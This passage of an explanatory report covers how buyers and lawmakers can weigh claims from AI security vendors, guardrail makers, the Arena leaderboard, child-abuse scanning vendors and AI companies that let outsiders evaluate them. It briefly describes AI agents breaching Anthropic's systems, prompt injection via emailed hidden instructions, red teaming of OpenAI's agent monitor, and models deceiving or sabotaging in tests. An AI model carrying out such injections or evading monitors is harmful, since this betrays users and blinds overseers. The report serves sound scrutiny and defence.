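Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, and Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, both put the 12-hour figure in their headlines. But Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If the 12 hours exclude those days, the figure covers only the route that worked. That is still useful, because a real attacker would also look for the easiest way in, but it doesn't mean that all of Anthropic's defences would fail within 12 hours.

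Cathedral's wider conclusion also goes beyond its evidence. Cathedral tested one company, and people familiar with the matter said it wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading AI developers. Breaking into a famous company demonstrates the problem well, but it cannot show how many other companies are equally exposed.

Anthropic's reply needs the same scrutiny. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring detected "part of" Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. A reader would want to know how large that part was and how long the agents had been inside by then. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, which is reassuring only if its records would have revealed such an intruder. Its list of what the agents did not reach is more useful because it is more specific. Anthropic also had a strong reason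 to be accurate about model weights, since a false statement could have led to lawsuits from investors.

The Post asked Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. He concluded that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, but he added that connecting outside applications to company systems is a problem for everyone. Cognition sells coding tools, as Anthropic does, so Stamos is not entirely neutral, but his assessment did not fully support either Cathedral or Anthropic. It is reasonable to see the intrusion as a serious lapse, and one that many other companies could suffer, without accepting Cathedral's claims about national security.

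### Developers that benefit from alarm

Alarming findings can also help an AI company by making its model look powerful. When OpenAI's o1 model was new, for example, Leicht argued that findings of worrying planning ability supported OpenAI's claim that it was on track to reach human-level AI.

He also distinguished what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it is likely to do (its propensities). News coverage favours capabilities. A model that sabotages its task in 1% of tests gets almost as dramatic a headline as one that does so in 50%, although the second would be far more dangerous to use. Evaluators who want attention therefore have little incentive to measure how often a behaviour occurs.

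Readers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same finding. If researchers instruct a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it then deceives them, worried readers will focus on the deception, while sceptics will point out that the instruction may have prompted it. To judge who is right, a reader needs to know how often the model deceived the researchers, what they had told it and which safeguards they had switched off. For a dangerous skill, the reader also needs to know how much the model would add to what a criminal could already do.

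Alarm about a model does not always help its developer. It may lead to stricter regulation, and a bank may not want to buy an agent with a reputation for deceiving its users. A frightening result in a system card could be a boast, an honest warning or both, and outsiders usually cannot establish the developer's motive.

### Critics with something to sell

The vendors' critics also have interests of their own. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes a vendor that alarms a company with automated red teaming and then sells it a guardrail, an example he admits is "somewhat speculative". He considers the red teaming useless as a diagnosis because no current language model resists every attack, so the vendor will always find something. Failing such a test therefore doesn't show that a company's system is unusually weak.

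Schulhoff also argues that most businesses have little to fear from these attacks. If a chatbot has no access to private data or other software, a user who tricks it into giving harmful information could have got the same information from a public model. The danger is greater with an agent that reads and sends email, because an attacker can cause a serious leak by emailing it hidden instructions to forward private messages, which is known as prompt injection. But he reports that most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities he sees come from ordinary security mistakes, such as giving a system access to too much data.

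Schulhoff runs a platform for crowdsourced red teaming and sells courses, a certification exam, private red teaming and security advice. He first recommends that companies get someone on their team who understands AI security deeply, and he refers them to his own course. He also says that these attacks are no concern in "99% of cases", but doesn't say which cases he counted. His claims need the same checks as a vendor's. But that part of his argument is more credible because telling most companies they don't have a problem is unlikely to help him sell them advice.

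### The cost of dismissing interested sources

Readers who reject everything a vendor publishes will miss real dangers. Cathedral found flaws that outside attackers could have used, and Apollo Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitors that OpenAI then fixed. Security vendors have the skills, the tools and often a financial reason to look for problems that nobody else is looking for.

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on how criminals misuse their models. In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the research and advisory company Forrester argues that security staff who dismiss these reports as hype leave their organisations unprepared. Only the company that runs a model can see much of what attackers do with it, so there may be no independent source to consult.

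Forrester calls AI companies' misuse reports marketing, designed to show that the company detected the misuse, stopped it and added protections. Even so, it finds that the reports mostly describe criminals using AI to speed up old methods such as phishing, rather than to invent new kinds of attack. That is less dramatic than one might expect from marketing, and it gives a bank reason to strengthen its existing defences before buying anything new.

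Forrester has its own interest in how companies respond. It recommends its own security framework, offers clients guidance sessions and advises security leaders to use the reports as "ammo" when asking for a bigger budget. When an executive's security team tells her about a frightening AI attack, the claim may therefore have passed through three organisations that each benefit if she takes it seriously.

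## Checking a vendor's claim about how well its product works

Once a bank accepts that its chatbot needs protection, vendors will show it accuracy figures. According to Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, guardrail vendors routinely claim to detect attacks with at least 95–98% accuracy. Mindgard sells red teaming, so it benefits when buyers doubt these figures, but simple arithmetic also gives buyers good reason to doubt them.

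### What 99% means

A guardrail's detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Precision depends on the other two rates and on how common harmful prompts are.

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives a million prompts a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A guardrail with a 99% detection rate flags 990 of them and misses ten. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Of the 10,980 prompts it flags, only about 9% are harmful. The table shows how the same guardrail would perform if harmful prompts were more common.

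| Harmful share of a million prompts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

Test sets tend to resemble the top of this table, because measuring detection takes many harmful prompts. Vendors often report an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. This guardrail's F1 score would be 99% on a test set that was half harmful and 17% on the bank's real traffic. Plain accuracy, the share of all prompts that a product classifies correctly, can be even less informative. The guardrail's accuracy is 99%, but a product that never raised an alarm would score 99.9% at this bank.

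The bank should therefore ask about false positives first. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 50%, while perfect detection would add only ten correct alarms a day. Low precision may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the prompt to a slower, more careful check, but a guardrail that blocks every prompt it flags would reject almost 10,000 legitimate requests a day. Having employees review each alarm for one minute would take 183 hours of work a day. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, including scans of private messages for child abuse material.

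A vendor can usually raise the detection rate by making a product more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described an example in its 2024 complaint against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and other venues. Evolv had advertised scanners that detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The school switched to a more sensitive setting, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. Under a settlement, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

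### How an honest figure can mislead

A vendor can test its product on material that suits it. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing on general-purpose text had found an accuracy of 53%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The FTC also alleged that the tool was trained to work well only on academic writing, although Workado had said it was developed using material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado must now have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection tools work. Under US law, all advertisers must have evidence for a claim before they make it, so it is reasonable to ask a vendor for that evidence.

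The language of the prompts can affect a guardrail's performance as much as their subject. In *Inside AI Guardrails* (2026), Sendín reports that Cisco AI Defense came top in a test on 80,000 Dutch prompts, with an F1 score of 84.5%. He advises companies to test guardrails in the languages and fields where they will use them.

A product may also have been trained on the test questions. This can happen by accident, since many developers use the same public datasets. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of content moderation tools, marks each guardrail it tested on that guardrail's own training data, so readers can discount the score. Mindgard says vendors know the main public tests and have almost certainly made sure their products do well on them, even if they never trained on the questions.

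The choice of rivals and scoring rules also affects the result. *Exstill* (2026), a developer's paper about an AI chip, compares the developer's two guardrails with four public ones on 72,229 test items. All four rivals date from 2025. For each test, the paper uses the better of two scores, one that counts "controversial" content as unsafe and one that counts it as safe. The paper discloses this, and the developers of Qwen3Guard, one of the rivals, report their results the same way. But a buyer such as a bank must choose one setting in advance, so it may get worse results than those published.

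Independent tests leave vendors fewer choices, but a vendor still decides which tests to publicise. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that the company's products held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an independent test by researchers at the European Commission. But Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) note in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that GuardBench mainly covered IBM's models, Meta's Llama Guard and a few related ones, which makes IBM's six places less impressive.

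### The best of ten versions

Suppose a vendor makes ten equally good versions of a guardrail, and chance makes each version's score vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3 points (1.54 standard deviations) above the true figure. If every version really detects 90% of attacks, the vendor can truthfully report that one of them detected 93%. The average excess is 1.1 points with two versions and 4.5 points with 50, so the first few versions add the most.

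In practice, some versions are better than others, so the highest score partly reflects real quality. If quality varies as much as luck does, about half of the top-scoring version's lead over the average version will be real. The vendor can remove the part due to luck by testing that version again on new questions and publishing only the second result.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Quality and luck are hard to separate on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), an influential public ranking of AI models. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, which developers often quote when they launch a model.

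In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions privately and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

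Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Arena calculated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the researchers' simulation of a much larger gain mixed up luck with real differences between versions. The simulation is weak evidence because the researchers' paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

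Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. But this supports the critics in one respect, because if two copies of the same model can finish four places apart, readers should ignore small differences in rank, whether or not a developer picked its best version.

The researchers disclosed an interest in the dispute. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than rival models. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

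More votes cannot help if visitors tried a different model from the one the developer releases. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Private testing also gives developers questions from real visitors, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to Arena's own ranking.

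Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. If a developer later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which helps correct a score that was high by luck. A developer that wants a public score before a model's general release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Developers can still keep poor results private, and Arena still shares visitors' conversations with them.

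In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed evaluations, which by June 2026 were bringing in $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, as Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Arena therefore takes money from companies whose models it ranks, as credit rating agencies do from companies they rate. Thousands of anonymous votes are harder to skew in a client's favour than an analyst's opinion, and there is no evidence that Arena has tried to skew them. But Arena decides which models to list and how often visitors see them. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena has also launched an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI can deviate from human values, and the same customers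 will want to score well on it.

### Secret tests run by companies that sell training data

Some companies keep their test questions secret, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) examines what else can go wrong when a company such as Scale AI both sells training data to developers and ranks their models. If the same people write the training answers and judge the test, those people may prefer models that have learned to answer as they do.

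The researchers simulated this with AI models in place of human judges. They trained one copy of a small model on answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o and another on answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude each judge the two copies on 805 questions. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose that copy 39% of the time. Changing the judge therefore moved the result by 12 percentage points, without any cheating or leaked questions. The effect could be larger or smaller with human judges. Maini also worked for DatologyAI, a company in the data business.

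### Guardrails compared with general-purpose models

A bank considering a specialised guardrail should find out whether a general-purpose model would work as well. Mariaccia and colleagues, two of whom work at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compared five guardrails with six general-purpose models. They simply asked each general-purpose model whether a prompt was harmful. All six ranked above all five guardrails on a score that combined detection and false alarms. The best guardrail, NVIDIA's NeMo, relied on an older general-purpose model, GPT-3.5.

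Two products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, missed nearly all openly harmful questions. This is partly because Meta designed Prompt Guard to spot attempts to trick a model, not harmful topics. A buyer who saw only the label "AI guardrail" might not notice the difference.

Within a year, specialised guardrails had caught up with general-purpose models on some tasks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best guardrails detected harmful content as well as the best general-purpose models (93–96%), with similarly few false positives, and guardrails were typically about five times faster. General-purpose models were mostly better at detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), but two guardrails came first on prompt injection (hidden instructions). The researchers stress that none of them sells guardrails, and note that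 the vendor Guardrails AI, by contrast, publishes an index in which its own products top most categories.

Even this careful comparison leaves open the bank's most important question, how many false alarms to expect, because its test of harmful prompts includes only 300 harmless ones. A guardrail that flagged none of the 300 could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. At this bank, that could mean anywhere from zero to 9,990 false alarms a day. The researchers ran the test five times, but repeating the same prompts does not show how a guardrail would handle different ones. They also left out borderline prompts, which probably cause many false alarms.

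Other tests have produced different results. In *Safety-Flag*, general-purpose models raised false alarms on an average of 33% of harmless items, compared with 4–19% for four specialised guardrails. One of these, Google's ShieldGemma 9B, had the fewest false alarms but missed half of the harmful items. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guardrails on the prompts, reasoning and answers of AI models, found the opposite problem with ShieldGemma models, which blocked large amounts of safe content. Both results may be correct, since the tests used different material and perhaps different settings. The bank cannot tell from either result how ShieldGemma would handle questions about mortgages. Guardrails also tend to protect less well under determined attack than on standard test sets.

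### What antivirus testing adds

Antivirus vendors and independent testers have argued for decades about what makes a test fair. In 2008 they founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose standard calls for testers to notify vendors, publish a test plan and let vendors comment. This can prevent mistakes, such as testing a product with its protection switched off, but it also gives vendors influence over the rules for testing their products.

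In 2018 the American tester NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It alleged that they had conspired to boycott testers who did not follow AMTSO's standard, and that vendors used contract terms to stop customers from having products tested without permission. NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike in 2019 and dropped the rest of the suit later that year, before any trial.

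CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs in 2017 to stop it from publishing unfavourable test results, but a judge refused to block them. When the companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew the results and admitted that they were inaccurate. Vendors therefore have a legitimate reason to want a chance to correct a test. A right to forbid tests goes much further, because the public will then see mainly the results that vendors like. Before signing a guardrail's licence, a bank should check whether it gives the vendor that right.

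### A short acceptance test

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, has published criteria for choosing an AI red teaming vendor. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises them. Good vendors produce results that others can reproduce, design tests for the customer's own system and have people verify serious findings. Warning signs include stock attacks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage and scores that nobody can explain. OWASP also advises buyers to ask how long a vendor keeps their data and who else receives it.

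Much of this applies to guardrails too. But volunteers, many of them from the security industry, write OWASP's guides, and AI security vendors are among the sponsors of its generative AI project. Their expertise is useful, but a preference for custom testing also benefits firms that sell it. Buyers should check whether any vendor on their shortlist contributed to the guide or sponsors the project.

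Mindgard warns that inexperienced buyers often ask the vendor how to test its product, which puts the vendor back in charge of the result. A bank can avoid this by taking the following steps:

1. **Set the pass mark first.** Before any demonstration, write down what the product must protect and how many false alarms a day the bank can handle. Zeltser also advises checking which features are available now and whether the bank already owns something that does the job.
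2. **Fix the version.** Have the vendor confirm in writing that the version and settings under test are the ones that the bank will receive.
3. **Measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.** Run 10,000 recent customer prompts through the guardrail on the bank's own systems, with personal details removed. If about 0.1% of prompts are harmful, almost every alarm will be false, and a 1% false positive rate will produce about 100. Staff can check that many in a day.
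4. **Measure detection on prompts that the vendor has never seen.** Someone who doesn't sell guardrails should write or choose them, in the languages that customers use. With 300 harmful prompts, a score of 99% means that the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably between 97% and nearly 100%.
5. **Test a cheap alternative.** Give the same prompts to a general-purpose model with a simple instruction, and compare cost and speed as well as errors.
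6. **Count every run.** If the vendor changes a setting after a poor result, test the new version on new prompts and keep both scores.
7. **Keep the right to test again.** The contract should let the bank retest after each update, share the results and leave without penalty if the product falls below the pass mark.

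## Content moderation and child-safety vendors as advocates for rules that create demand

A bank can refuse to buy a guardrail that fails its tests. If a law required every bank to have one, vendors would gain customers without persuading each of them. Lawmakers need to know what a technology can do before they require it, and the people who know the most about it are often the ones selling it. The EU's long dispute over scanning for child sexual abuse material shows how hard it is to separate their advice from salesmanship.

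### Thorn and the EU's scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could oblige online services to search for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult befriends a child to abuse them. A court or independent authority would order a search if other measures had not reduced the risk enough. The original draft also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Services would have had to check these messages on the user's device before encryption, which is called client-side scanning.

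Thorn, a US nonprofit, campaigned for the proposal. It also sells Safer, software that compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images and uses AI to recognise new ones. According to *Thorny questions hit European Commission over proposal for surveillance of uploads* (Meyer, 2023), Thorn's customers included Slack, Flickr and OpenAI, which used only the fingerprint check.

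In September 2023 Balkan Insight and other European news outlets published an investigation into the campaign. One version, *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance*, quotes a letter that Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, sent to Thorn days before she presented the proposal. She wrote that Thorn had helped provide evidence "that has served as the basis to draft this proposal". Thorn had paid a lobbying firm more than €600,000 for 2022 and had met the staff of several other commissioners. After the proposal's launch, Thorn offered expertise for a database at a planned EU Centre. The Centre would vet scanning tools and supply them to smaller companies.

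Balkan Insight wrote in its English text, quoted in *CSAM Detection Organizations Are Like Any Other Business*, that Thorn sold its tools "for a profit". Thorn told reporters that its Safer software made no profit and that the organization relied on donations to cover its other costs. Sales still help a nonprofit pay its staff and grow, so Thorn had a conflict of interest whether or not Safer made a profit. Thorn may also have believed that wider use of its software would protect more children.

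In a letter to the European Parliament, Johansson (2023) denied any undue influence. She said the consultation had been broad and the proposal left companies free to choose their technology. She also wrote that the new obligations "will create a demand" for detection tools, and considered this demand an advantage because competition would improve the tools.

Johansson pointed out that the proposal's opponents, including big technology companies that did not want regulation, had interests too. Service providers would have had to pay for the scanning, and in the public consultation only 12.5% of them supported a legal duty to detect known abuse material, while 6% supported one for new material.

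Thorn's potential earnings are hard to estimate. Google, Meta and Microsoft already had their own detection tools, and the EU Centre was supposed to give companies free technology. Much would have depended on whether the Centre chose Safer and what it paid.

### The papers that the Commission withheld

A journalist asked the Commission in June 2022 for its communications with Thorn. The Commission withheld all or part of three policy papers and the minutes of a meeting, arguing that publishing them would harm Thorn's commercial interests. It later added that Thorn had shared the information to provide expertise, not to influence the proposal.

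The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) called that distinction "far removed from reality". The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, concluded that Thorn's input "did very much inform" the Commission's decisions, and that withholding so much was maladministration. The Commission still refused to release more, although national authorities had already given the journalist the papers.

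*EU-backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws, manufacturer admits* (Muffett, 2024), a repost of an article by the news outlet Follow the Money, describes the papers. In one of them, Thorn acknowledged that reducing false alarms involved "a trade off in how much illegal material is found".

Thorn gave Swedish officials, but not the Commission, another paper that discussed homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to analyse data without decrypting it. Thorn's founder, Kutcher, promoted this method in the European Parliament as a way to detect abuse "without ever looking at the image". Months earlier, Thorn had written in the paper that devices on the market lacked the processing power to use the method at scale. Thorn's written advice was more careful than his speech, which is a good reason to publish such advice.

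### One accuracy figure, two meanings

The European Commission's *Comments of the services of the Commission on some elements* defended abuse-detection technology against a critical study. It put the accuracy of tools for detecting new abuse images at "significantly above 90%" and said that companies could set it to 99.9%, "according to the providers". At 99.9%, it explained, one in every thousand flagged messages would be flagged wrongly.

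The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Commission proposal on preventing and combating child sexual abuse* (2023) interpreted Thorn's 99.9% differently, as a measure of both sensitivity (the share of abuse images that the tool detects) and specificity (the share of harmless images that it correctly ignores). If so, one in a thousand harmless images would trigger a false alarm. Thorn reported that Safer found 80% of the abuse images in its test at this setting, which is hard to reconcile with a sensitivity of 99.9%.

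A service with ten million images a day, 1,000 of them abusive, would have about one false alarm a day under the Commission's definition and about 10,000 under the other. The Research Service added that the test method would make Thorn's figures difficult for independent experts to check. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the proposal, accused the Commission of taking "vague supplier claims at face value".

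The Commission replied that staff at the EU Centre would remove obvious mistakes before reports reached the police. That would protect innocent people from investigation, but strangers might still look at their private photographs.

A European Parliamentary Research Service study (2023) found that tools for detecting known child sexual abuse images were accurate, while tools for detecting new images and grooming were substantially less accurate. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, complained in *Study ‘risks decades of progress’ in fight against child sexual abuse online* that the researchers had not consulted widely enough. The foundation also produces detection technology, so it had an interest in the study's conclusions as well as relevant experience.

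### Two moves from Europol to Thorn

Two officials at Europol, the EU's police agency, later took positions at Thorn. The European Ombudsman treated the two moves differently in its February 2025 *Decision on how the EU Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation (Europol) dealt* with them.

The first official told Europol about his new job roughly two months before he started it. He stayed in his post until then, working on matters directly related to Thorn's interests. A staff committee had recommended conditions on the move, but because of human error the decision-makers apparently never considered this advice, and they approved the move without any. The Ombudsman found maladministration. Breyer, the former member of the European Parliament who brought the complaint, says the official had worked on an AI pilot project for detecting abuse material and later registered as a lobbyist at the German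 parliament.

The second official left Europol in 2022 and joined Thorn's board the following year. Europol had recognised a possible conflict of interest and imposed conditions, and the Ombudsman did not object to its decision.

Europol argued that no actual conflict had occurred and that it had never bought anything from Thorn. The Ombudsman criticised Europol for allowing the risk of a conflict to arise and keeping no record of having assessed it, but she did not find that the first official had favoured Thorn. Europol has since promised a procedure that lets it move departing staff to other work or remove their access to information. An AI evaluator could do the same when a researcher accepts a job at a developer whose model she is testing.

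### The law in December 2026

Thorn influenced the first draft of the EU proposal but did not control the outcome. More than four years after the proposal, the EU has not adopted a general duty to scan. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the original plan to scan encrypted messages.

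Temporary EU rules that allowed companies to scan voluntarily lapsed on 3 April 2026, and Thorn (2026) joined more than 240 organisations in condemning the gap. In *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, Thorn predicted that new legislation would probably take 12 to 18 months. But the EU renewed the rules in July, and they now run until 2028, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). Thorn's forecast may have been reasonable at the time, since Parliament's president used an unusual manoeuvre to get the renewal passed.

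*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes where the negotiations stood on 2 December, six days before negotiators hoped to finish. The Council and Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament instead wants compulsory searches, but only of suspects, and Rudl reports that it also insists that a judge approve the searches and that they cover only known material. A leaked Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association fears this could allow client-side scanning after all.

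Parliament's version would create little demand for software that recognises new images, the kind whose accuracy is most in doubt. Permanent voluntary scanning would preserve the existing market. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan under the voluntary rules, and Yubo told the Commission during the consultation that it used Thorn's tools.

### Age checks in Britain and Australia

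Laws that restrict access to websites by age create a similar market for age assurance, which includes checking identity documents and estimating age from a face. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use highly effective age checks. The vendors' trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, had spent years assuring politicians that the technology was ready. Soon after the requirement took effect, it reported about five million additional checks a day.

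In November 2024, Australia's parliament voted to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, without waiting for the results of a large government-funded trial of age-assurance technology. The trial's final report, released in September 2025, concluded that age assurance could be private, efficient and effective, but that no single method suited every situation and face-based age estimates were less dependable for people close to the age limit.

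The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that tests and certifies age-assurance products, ran the trial. It does not sell age checks itself, but its usual customers do, and it can expect more work when governments make the checks compulsory. It nevertheless reported that some vendors were preparing to keep more personal data than necessary in case regulators asked for it.

The trial examined whether age checks could work, not whether the ban would benefit children. Readers can easily mistake a finding that the checks could work for support for the law.

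The US standards agency NIST has weaker commercial ties to the industry. It runs developers' face-based age estimators on the same photographs and publishes the results for each. In its first report, in 2024, the best performer had an average error of 3.1 years on a set of visa photographs. An estimator with that error may be good enough to keep a ten-year-old off a pornography site, but it cannot reliably separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds.

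### What outsourced moderators are paid to get right

Many platforms hire outside companies to decide which posts break their rules. The contracts are rarely public, so most of what is known comes from moderators and leaked documents. In 2019 Casey Newton reported in The Verge on a site in Phoenix where the outsourcing company Cognizant moderated posts for Facebook. Cognizant's reviewers checked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and Facebook checked some of the reviewers' work. Facebook's target was 95% accuracy, and a decision counted as correct only if the moderator also gave the correct reason under Facebook's policy.

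The time moderators have for each item also matters. Time magazine reported in 2022 that the outsourcing company Sama expected its moderators in Nairobi to spend about 50 seconds on each one. Court cases provide less evidence about the quality of decisions because they mostly concern harm to moderators. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle one such case in California.

In content moderation, "accuracy" means agreement with the client. If a platform's policy allows a harmful kind of post, a moderator who leaves it up is counted as accurate, and the vendor has little financial reason to question the policy. The client also checks the work, so the public usually doesn't see the errors or the targets. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms, but these examine the platform rather than each contractor.

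### From moderation to AI safety

Some of these companies now work on AI safety. ActiveFence, which began by tracking harmful content for online platforms, expanded into red teaming and guardrails for generative AI. Accenture, Anthropic's partner in the new evaluation practice, has been one of Facebook's largest moderation contractors. Time reported in 2023 that Sama's workers had labelled descriptions of abuse and violence that OpenAI used to build a safety filter.

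People who have spent years tracking extremists or child abusers know slang and tricks that a software engineer would miss. But a red-teaming contract modelled on content moderation could reward the team for the number of prompts it tries, or for how often it agrees with the developer's definition of harm. Such a team might never report that the definition is too narrow. A developer can counter this by paying for time rather than volume and asking the team to look for harms that its policy does not cover.

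Thorn has also helped write standards for AI companies. In 2024 it and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, led an effort to set child-safety commitments, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta adopted. These included removing abuse material from training data and detecting it in user inputs and model outputs. Most people would support both aims, and both require the kind of technology that Thorn sells.

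### Telling advice from capture

A law can be justified even if its advocates profit from it. Fire alarm manufacturers benefit from rules that require alarms, but the alarms save lives. Excluding vendors would leave lawmakers with less information about what the tools can do. Involving them risks regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Four signs help distinguish capture from useful advice.

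Thorn's entry in the EU lobbying register accurately described it as a charity but did not state how much it earned from its product Safer. A better disclosure would include the vendor's income from the product, its main customers and how the proposed law would affect demand.

Someone independent should test the product under the conditions the law would create, and officials who quote the result should be able to define it. The EU proposal did badly by this standard because two institutions gave the same percentage different meanings.

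**Officials have compared alternatives, including ones that nobody sells.** The Commission considered detecting abusers from metadata, such as whom they contact and how often. It rejected this partly because metadata cannot identify the children in abuse images. It also cited a Stanford survey in which no company had found metadata effective for detecting such images. Critics may dispute that conclusion, but they can examine the Commission's reasons.

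The Research Service found that the Commission had consulted widely and met its transparency requirements. Officials met six representatives of privacy groups in February 2021, for example, and held another meeting with 25 companies and industry bodies. According to the 2023 investigation, however, Johansson never received EDRi or accepted an invitation from the Dutch child-abuse hotline Offlimits, whose director thought the proposal would not help children. Consultation can therefore be extensive even when access to the person in charge is unequal. A record of who met her and which recommendations ended up in the draft would be more informative than a list of consultations.

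## Judging the terms on which an AI company lets outsiders evaluate it

Lawmakers who doubt a vendor's figures can ask someone else to test the product, but outsiders need a frontier AI company's permission to check its claims about an unreleased model. That permission comes with conditions that limit what evaluators can discover and what everyone else can read, so readers need to know the conditions before deciding how much the findings are worth.

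### Producing facts and judging evidence

Which conditions matter most depends on the evaluator's job. In notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes fact generation from evidence analysis. Fact generation means testing something, such as whether an AI agent can get past a company's monitoring. Evidence analysis means judging whether the known facts, many of them from the company, support a conclusion about risk.

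METR has both tested an AI company's systems and reviewed an argument that a company had already made. In an exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its existing models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. For instance, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

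An evaluator who gathers facts firsthand needs access to the real system, enough time, and the freedom to choose the tests. An evaluator who judges the company's evidence needs complete records, because the company can steer the conclusion by leaving something out. Shlegeris suspects that outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts during the period of greatest danger. If he is right, even a thorough evaluator will rely mostly on the company's own figures, and readers should find out which of those figures the evaluator checked.

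Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion depends on facts it leaves out, though he doesn't mean it as an insult. Suppose an evaluator writes that a company's monitor missed 12 of 100 attacks. Readers can't repeat the test, but they can decide for themselves whether 12 is too many. If the evaluator writes only that confidential tests showed the monitor was adequate, readers must trust the evaluator's idea of "adequate" as well as its honesty.

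### What each term can hide

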